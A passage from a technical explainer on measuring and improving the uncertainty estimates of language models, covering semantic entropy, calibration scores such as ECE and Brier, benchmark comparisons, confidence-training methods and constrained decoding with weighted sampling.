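Variation here is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average estimate, and the table gives the median over the photos. Someone who sends a photo once gets one number and can't see this variation. The low figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 means its estimates for the same photo were usually close together, but they could all be too high or too low.

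Estimates in grams are easy to compare, but most answers are sentences, and two sentences can differ without disagreeing. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), nearly every response at temperature 0.7 was a new text, so a count of different texts would make almost any answer look uncertain. Grouping the samples by meaning, as Kuhn and colleagues did with the answers about Paris, avoids this. The resulting measure is known as semantic entropy:

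H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of samples in group k, and ln is the natural logarithm, so the entropy is measured in nats. The original method weights the samples by their probabilities, but simple counts also work when the probabilities aren't available. If ten samples split six to four between two meanings, the entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or 0.67 nats.

| How ten samples divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
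|---|---|
| All ten the same | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 |
| Six and four | 0.67 |
| Five and five | 0.69 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A six-to-four split is consistent with the more common meaning having a true share of anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Ten identical answers don't rule out a serious alternative, since an answer with a 10% probability will be missing from ten samples about 35% of the time. More samples give a better estimate, but each one requires generating another response.

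The grouping can also go wrong. "Born in Queens" implies "born in New York City", but the reverse isn't true, so a rule that grouped answers only if each implied the other would separate these answers even when both are correct. A looser rule would merge them, but might also merge answers that differ in something the user cares about. Whole biographies are harder to group, because two versions can agree on the birthplace and disagree about a date, so it makes more sense to check their facts one at a time.

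Users can reword the prompt when a service doesn't let them change the temperature. An answer at 51% may change if a word is replaced with a synonym, while one at 99% probably won't. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* measured how much small changes to the prompt alter the output at temperature zero. The share of distinct texts rose from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures count any difference in the text, so the answers may have changed much less. The new prompt also has to keep the same meaning, because changing "Is it far?" to "Is it too far to walk?" may change the answer for that reason alone.

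### When every sample is wrong

All of these checks measure whether the model clearly favours one answer, but that answer can be wrong. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how often this happens. They asked models each four-option general knowledge question ten times, and called an answer consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times.

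| Model | Temperature | Questions with a consistent answer | Consistent but wrong | Share of consistent answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 18% | 81% |
| | 1.0 | 94% | 16% | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 | 99% | 29% | 71% |
| | 1.0 | 98% | 29% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3 | 96% | 15% | 84% |
| | 1.0 | 87% | 10% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 79% | 22% | 73% |
| | 1.0 | 50% | 7% | 86% |

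At a temperature of 0.3, the three larger models gave the same wrong answer at least nine times in ten on 15% to 29% of all the questions. Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong.

For some models, a consistent answer is more likely to be right at a higher temperature. When Llama 3 8B was consistent at temperature 1, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 73% at the lower temperature, but it was consistent on far fewer questions. Temperature made almost no difference for Mixtral. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and they had to give the letter of the answer without first working through the question. Newer models may be consistently wrong less often, but consistency still would not prove that an answer is right.

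Asking a different model is a stricter test than rewording the question. In the airport experiment by Huang and colleagues, distributions from different sizes of Llama differed more than those from one model given different prompts. But models trained on much of the same web text can make the same mistake, so a reliable source is a better check for a fact such as a birthplace.

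## Stated confidence: whether 90% sure means right nine times in ten

Researchers can ask a model to state how sure it is of an answer as a number, such as 90%, which they call verbalized confidence. This takes one response, whereas repeated sampling takes ten or more, and it works even with services that hide their token probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

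### Scoring a stated confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions, says 90% each time and gets six right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the two figures. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then average these differences, giving bins with more answers more weight:

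ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. All ten answers in the example fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. It takes the difference between the stated confidence p and the outcome y (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares it, and averages over all answers:

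Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Each of the six right answers contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the four wrong ones 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33. If the model had said 60% each time, it would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Lower is better for both measures.

If an answer's chance of being right is a and the model states p, the average Brier score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is zero only when p equals a, so a model gets its best (lowest) average score by stating its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term shrinks as a rises from 50% towards 100%, so if two models are equally well calibrated, the more accurate one usually scores better.

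A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. That requires higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

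| Stated confidence on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row is badly overconfident, but someone who knew how its stated confidence relates to its accuracy could accept every answer at 95% and check every answer at 85%. If the numbers are too high by a steady amount, a developer can correct them using a set of solved questions, but this doesn't help when right and wrong answers get the same number.

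### From token probabilities to stated percentages

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) helped establish that models have usable information about their own accuracy. In one of its methods, researchers show a model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the token "true". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after later training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) showed that for models trained on human preferences, stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities, although it still tended to be too high.

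In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the before-and-after comparison on six newer open models. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and read the probabilities the models assigned to the letters A to D. They also tested the trained models with and without the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The table gives the ECE for the larger model in each family.

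| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | With chat format as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Across all six models, the later training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13, and the chat format added another 0.03. Good calibration in a base model's token probabilities doesn't carry over to the percentages it writes. The base version of Qwen3 30B, for example, had an ECE of 0.40 when it stated a percentage for each option.

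### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares leading commercial models on 200 original four-option questions that are kept private. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble is after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter are precise calculations, and a third quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

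The prompt requires a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times at temperature 1. The main measure is the Brier score. A model that guessed at random and always gave 25% confidence would average 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

If a model refused or gave an unreadable reply, the researchers substituted a random answer with 25% confidence. The average penalty for a refusal is therefore 0.1875, compared with 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90% confidence, so refusing can protect a model's score. Most refusals came from OpenAI's models and the older Gemini models, which often declined the book questions on copyright grounds. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, 18.7% of the time.

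The last column, calculated from the published accuracy, shows the Brier score each model would have had if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with one constant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
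| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
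| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but it effectively tied with Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score. Opus was ahead before rounding, by far less than the variation between runs. If each model had given the same confidence for every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and Opus 0.182 (lower is better). Opus caught up because varying its confidence from question to question improved its score by 0.079, while Gemini's improved by only 0.040.

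GPT-5 Standard had a slightly lower ECE than Opus, so which model is best calibrated depends on the score used. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by stating the same confidence for every answer. Nearly all its confidence levels were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they were only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

The human tester gained more from varying their confidence than any of the models did. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the tester was one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 28% of the unknowable questions right, close to chance. The better models' stated confidence on these questions was 25%, but they were right far more often, which counts against their calibration. Their higher accuracy may be because one person wrote all the options and the right ones followed some pattern.

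### Hard questions, easy questions and the model's own answers

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a plan they had registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. Models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy, and most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

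Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, in which they could change difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability for any guess. With a margin of 1 year, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%.

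Like models, people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and this pattern doesn't require any special bias. A model that gave 75% confidence for every answer would be overconfident on questions it got right half the time and underconfident on questions it nearly always got right. Anything that makes confidence respond too weakly to difficulty has a similar effect.

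The five reasoning models responded to difficulty much better than the six ordinary ones. On LifeEval, their average stated confidence was 53.5%, close to the true figure of 54.2%. For the ordinary models, it was 66.5%, compared with a true figure of 52.8%. By contrast, Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse on abstention.

A model's stated confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer already filled in and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The six open models were on average 18 percentage points more confident when it appeared in their own turn, and GPT-5.2 was 11 points more confident. The researchers call this ownership bias, and it runs opposite to the well-known tendency of models to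 agree with users.

The two prompts for stated percentages also differed slightly in wording (one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer"), so the position of the answer may not explain the whole gap. The gap also varied by task. For Qwen3 30B, it was 35 points on MMLU and less than 1 point on school mathematics. Even so, pasting an answer into a new conversation as a user's message before asking how reliable it is seems an easy precaution.

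### Why the studies disagree

Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench, but the models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by 9 points. In the ownership experiment, the models' confidence in four mutually exclusive options should have totaled 100%, but it totaled roughly 200% to 300% when the answers appeared as their own.

The prompt probably explains much of that last figure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the model about every option in turn, so three-quarters of the answers it was asked about were wrong, and it wouldn't have chosen most of them. ConfidenceBench asked only about the answer the model chose. Results also vary by model. In ConfidenceBench, expected calibration error ranged from 0.067 to 0.344 across models given the same prompt and questions.

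Difficulty explains some of the rest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't fit that explanation. It had the lowest ECE of the 11 models on LifeEval, 0.025, and the second-highest of the 15 on ConfidenceBench, 0.198, although it was right more often on ConfidenceBench. Claude Sonnet 4 was also much worse calibrated on ConfidenceBench. A likely reason is that it's clear from LifeEval's questions how uncertain the answer is. Guessing an age at death to within a year is obviously hard, but there is no such sign of a misremembered word or a slip in a calculation. The two tests also used different prompts, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

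### The signal inside the model

A model might state the wrong confidence because it has no information about its own accuracy, or because it doesn't use the information it has. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such information inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers asked each question 50 times and recorded how often the model was right, along with its internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer. They then trained a probe, like those Tsvilodub and colleagues used in the flight experiment, to predict the model's accuracy from that activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe, trained on activity from a prompt that asked the model only for its confidence, predicted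 the number it would state.

Each probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the model's internal activity, which defines a direction in that space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be almost at right angles, so the model stores the two signals about as separately as if they were unrelated. Sets of ten directions overlapped barely more than single ones.

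The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions changed with the prompt. The researchers also measured the confidence direction by subtracting the average activity for low confidence from that for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The similarity between the two directions reached 0.26 when the model only had to state its confidence, and −0.63 when it had to state its confidence and solve the problem in the same response. The researchers call this "reasoning contamination". The name may be misleading, because the combined prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, and they took the measurements before the model had written anything.

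To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes, the researchers added it to the model's internal activity at varying strengths. Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 65% without the change, fell to 23% when they pushed the activity one way, and rose to 99% when they pushed it the other way.

They then used the accuracy probe to choose the strength for each question. This lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The improvement shows that the accuracy signal is good enough to correct the stated number. A developer with access to the model's internals could instead display the probe's estimate directly.

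Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. The spread of its probabilities for the first token of the answer scored 0.70, and a probe scored 0.81. All these models are small, and nobody has shown the same gap in the leading commercial models.

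### Why training may cause overconfidence

One explanation is how benchmarks are scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers, so guessing never scores worse than "I don't know", just as with the simplest training reward. Developers choose and train models to do well on these benchmarks, which favours models that guess.

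Suppose a test has 100 questions worth one point each, and two models both know the answers to 60 of them. On the other 40, model A says "I don't know" and model B guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time. On average, B gets 10 more right answers than A, but also 30 wrong ones. Which model ranks higher depends on how many points the test deducts for a wrong answer.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score of A | Score of B | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
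|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 25% |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| 3 | 60 | −20 | 75% |
| 9 | 60 | −200 | 90% |

The last column follows from the average score of a guess. If the chance of being right is c and a wrong answer loses k points, that average is c − k(1 − c), which is positive when c is above k / (1 + k). A benchmark could state k in its instructions so that models can adjust how cautiously they answer. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for made-up answers can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

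"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that some errors start in pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, its theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because a model can assign sensible probabilities to many dates and still have to produce one of them.

The exam argument explains why a model guesses, but it doesn't explain as well why the model then says it is 95% sure. A benchmark that ignores stated confidence gives an answer the same score whether the model says 95% or 30%. Human preferences could explain the high stated confidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so preference training would favour responses that sound sure whether or not they are right. The two explanations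 are compatible, and both fit the worse calibration after post-training, but comparing models before and after post-training can't show how much each contributes.

### Training with the Brier score

If rewards cause the problem, a different reward should reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer and a confidence after its reasoning, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer:

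reward = y − (p − y)²

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) rewards a model for both correct answers and accurate stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 60%, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one loses 0.36. If the model states confidence p and its chance of being right is a, the average reward is a² − (p − a)², which is highest when p equals a. When a is 60%, for example, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27.

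A model gains nothing by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence, although doing so would be perfectly calibrated. That earns exactly 0, while an answer with a probability a > 0 of being right earns a² on average if the model states its confidence honestly. Some other proper scoring rules can favor deliberately wrong answers. Under the common logarithmic penalty, an honest 50% loses 0.69, so an answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 the model would get by being wrong on purpose.

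Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack information. The other columns give averages over six datasets not used in training.

| Version | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
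|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a similar experiment on mathematics, expected calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the ordinary reward.

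On HotpotQA, the model trained with the ordinary reward (middle row) had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an error rate of 37%, the same figures it would get by saying 100% every time. Its ECE was lower than the base model's only because more of its answers were right. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, its ECE rose.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so answers given as "90% sure" could easily be right seven times in ten.

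### Too few low numbers to learn from

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason this kind of training can fall short. Before training, the three reasoning models it studied stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards for responses it actually produces. If a model states a confidence below 50% in one response out of 20, a batch of eight responses will contain no such number about two-thirds of the time. Training on that batch then can't reward low numbers, even if they would have scored well. The researchers prove that the push towards or away from each number is at most proportional to how often the model already states it.

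After Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell, but its AUROC stayed flat and its stated confidence remained bunched at a few high values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR may have helped more than these results suggest, since average AUROC for mathematics on the paper's final tests rose from 0.72 before RLCR to 0.82 after it.

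Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The researchers replace the confidence stated in each response with a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, the right responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which average 60% over the 50 attempts. The researchers then select the same number of examples for each target, so that low targets are as common as high ones. They train the model on the stated confidence in all the selected responses, but on the reasoning only in the right ones.

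| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The combination did best on every measure in the table, and the preliminary round also helped four other training methods. Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone improved calibration but made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

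Cacioli registered a plan to fine-tune Gemma 3 4B, without reinforcement learning, to state its confidence. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right. This unintentionally removed almost every example of low confidence. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 points. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

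He then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change he made after seeing the results, so this part needs independent confirmation. AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the targets among the questions as a check, AUROC stayed at chance, so the model had learned something about which answers were right. But accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, and the model now almost always stated one of two numbers, because it had got most of the training questions right either every time or never. It was right on 22% of the answers it marked 5% and on 77% of those it marked 95%.

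## Constraints on a single output: token masks and weighted sampling

Some models in ConfidenceBench gave replies that the researchers' software couldn't read. A developer who controls the decoder can prevent this by blocking every token that would break the format. This method, called constrained decoding, works well for hard constraints such as valid JSON. But it changes how likely the remaining answers are, sometimes drastically, and it can't enforce a soft constraint such as friendliness. Methods that generate several texts and weight them can handle both kinds of constraint better, but they take more computation.

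### How a token mask works

At each step, a program called a parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens the rules allow next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking, and scales up the rest so that they add up to one again:

p(x) = p₀(x) / Z for an allowed token x, and 0 for any other

Here p₀(x) is the model's original probability for the token, and Z is the total original probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a form accepts only a whole number, and the model's next token would be "90" with probability 40%, "80" with 10%, "very" with 30% and "about" with 20%. The mask removes "very" and "about". Z is 0.5, so "90" rises to 80% and "80" to 20%.

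According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), the method works with any model that generates one token at a time, and with both greedy decoding and sampling. It needs the model's token probabilities, so someone using a service that hides them can only use the constraints the provider offers.

In principle, a mask makes every finished output follow the rules. But a JSON file cut off by a length limit is still invalid, and the masking software can have faults. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), which introduces a masking tool, reports that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs. The guarantee also covers only the form of the output. A mask can ensure that a date field contains a date, but not that the date is correct.

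Speed used to be a bigger drawback, because the decoder has to determine which tokens are allowed at every step, and a vocabulary can have more than 100,000. For formal grammars, software can now do most of this work in advance. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained decoding for Java, Go, Python and JSON with a prescribed set of fields.

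### Why masking changes the odds

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. Under this rule, a model writing about house prices can get as far as "a 30-yr fixed mortg" but can't then add "age".

Suppose the model can begin with the token "mortg", which it gives a probability of 90%, or "home", which it gives 10%. Only 1% of the texts it generates after "mortg" obey the rule to the end, for instance by using "mortg." as an abbreviation, compared with 90% of those after "home".

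| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Probability of both | Correct share of valid outputs | Share with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% | 91% | 10% |

If the model wrote 1,000 texts without a mask, about 99 would be valid, and 90 of those would begin with B. With a mask, all 1,000 would be valid, but only 100 would begin with B. The mask allows A because at least one valid text begins that way, however unlikely it is. It blocks "age" at the next step, when the decoder can no longer choose "home". Greedy decoding with the mask would begin with A every time.

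Park, Wang and colleagues identified this distortion in grammar-constrained decoding in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). The outputs can be grammatical but very unlikely under the model, and Park and colleagues argue that they are often poor as a result. A mild example would be an abbreviation like "mortg." in the middle of a formal letter.

Rejection sampling gets the right proportions by generating complete texts without a mask and discarding the invalid ones. In the example, it generates about ten texts for each one it keeps. If only one text in a million were valid, it would have to generate about a million texts for each one it keeps.

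*TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes three corrections that take less computation. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, generates texts one after another with the mask on and adjusts the token probabilities as it goes. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a complete text and repeatedly revises it. Sequential Monte Carlo works on several partial texts at once.

### Required fields

A mask can also hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model copies details from a vet's notes into a database that requires every dog's weight as a whole number, and one dog's weight is missing from the notes. Without a mask, the model would write "unknown" with probability 90%, "20" with 6% and "30" with 4%. The mask removes "unknown" and scales up the other two, to 60% for "20" and 40% for "30". Greedy decoding will then pick "20" every time, and the database entry will look just like a weight that the vet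 measured.

A better model wouldn't prevent this, because the mask would leave even a model that always detected missing facts with no permitted way to report one in this field. The simplest remedy is to let the field be empty or contain "unknown". That makes abstention possible but doesn't ensure it. The models in ClinDet-Bench had such an option and still often gave a definite answer.

The software could also record Z, which is only 0.1 for this field. A low Z is a warning that the mask has removed most of what the model was likely to write. It doesn't show why, since Z would be just as low if the model had been about to write "twenty" or "about 20".

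### One target for hard and soft constraints

To correct the odds, a developer first has to say what they should be. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, multiply the model's probability of each complete text by a score for how well it meets the constraint, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

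g(x) = p(x) Φ(x) / Σ p(y) Φ(y)

Here p(x) is the model's probability of the text x, Φ(x) is the text's nonnegative score, and the sum runs over every possible text y. A hard constraint scores every text 0 or 1, so invalid texts get probability 0 and valid ones keep their relative probabilities. This gives B its 91%. A soft constraint uses graded scores.

Suppose a model can answer a complaint in three ways, and a developer wants a friendly reply:

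| Reply | Model's probability | Friendliness score | Share with graded score | Share if 0.5 is the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 60% | 0.2 | 31% | 0% |
| Polite | 30% | 0.6 | 46% | 75% |
| Warm | 10% | 0.9 | 23% | 25% |

The curt reply still comes up 31% of the time with the graded score, because the model gives it a high probability. The developer can make the constraint stronger by squaring the scores, which reduces the curt reply to 11% and raises the warm one to 38%. How often each reply comes up therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, and somebody has to choose that size.

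A score can, for example, measure how closely a text fits "about 200 words", or come from a simulation or another language model's rating. Several scores can be multiplied together, so a zero on any one of them rules the text out. Each score applies to one text at a time, so distributional constraints need a different method.

The formula defines the right probabilities but doesn't provide a way to sample from them. Adding up p(y)Φ(y) over every possible text is infeasible, so the methods below approximate the distribution.

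### Sequential Monte Carlo on the two-token example

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several texts, usually called particles, at the same time. This example uses ten particles, the five-letter rule, and the earlier probabilities for A and B. To keep the arithmetic short, the example is simplified so that the token after A or B determines whether the text obeys the rule.

1. **Propose.** The program adds a token to each particle, with the mask on. On average, nine particles begin with A and one with B.
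2. **Weight.** Every particle starts with a weight of 1. At each step, the program multiplies the weight by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling. Z is 1 at the first step, since the rule allows both A and B. At the next step it is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The nine A particles now have a combined weight of 0.09 and the B particle has 0.9, which is 91% of the total.
3. **Resample.** The program draws ten new particles from the old ones, each time picking a particle with a probability proportional to its weight, and then makes all the weights equal. On average, about nine of the new particles are copies of the B text. They can differ from one another from the next token onwards.

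The program repeats these steps until all the texts are finished. The weights alone would correct the odds in this short example, but resampling helps with longer texts because the program stops extending particles that are unlikely to satisfy the constraint.

Resampling at every step would discard variety unnecessarily, so Loula and colleagues do it only when the weights are very uneven. They measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 0.99² / (9 × 0.01² + 0.9²), or about 1.2. The ten particles are equivalent to little more than one, so the program would resample.

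Ten particles may not be enough, though. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them begins with B, and reweighting cannot add a particle that was never sampled. With 50 particles, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

### Loula and colleagues' four tasks

Loula and colleagues tested the method on tasks in which a program can check an unfinished output. They combined a grammar check, which needs little enough computation to use as a mask, with a check that needs more computation and affects only the weights.

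| Task | Grammar check | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| State the goal of a block-stacking problem in a planning language | Valid syntax for a goal | Simulates a known plan and sees whether the result meets the goal so far |
| Write Python code for data analysis | None | Runs the finished lines on a test case and looks for errors |
| Turn a question into a database query in SQL | Valid SQL | Sees whether each column belongs to the tables in the query |
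| Propose a drug-like molecule after seeing 20 examples | Valid chemical notation | Sees whether the unfinished molecule is still valid |

The additional checks catch mistakes that a grammar can't. For example, a query that selects a stadium's name from the "concert" table can be syntactically valid SQL but still fail because the name is in a different table.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, except for the Python task, which used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows scores with ten particles, measured by accuracy for the first three tasks and by a standard measure of drug-likeness, from 0 to 1, for molecules. Where a method produces weighted particles, the table shows the weighted average of their scores, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best one.

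| Method | Planning goals | Python | SQL | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Grammar mask | 0.09 | – | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Mask and weights | 0.08 | – | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Mask, weights and additional check | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| The same with resampling (full method) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Adding weights to the mask, which matters so much for A and B, made only a modest difference here. It raised the score by about 0.04 for SQL and molecules and did not improve it for planning goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that masks may distort these formal languages less than they distort ordinary prose.

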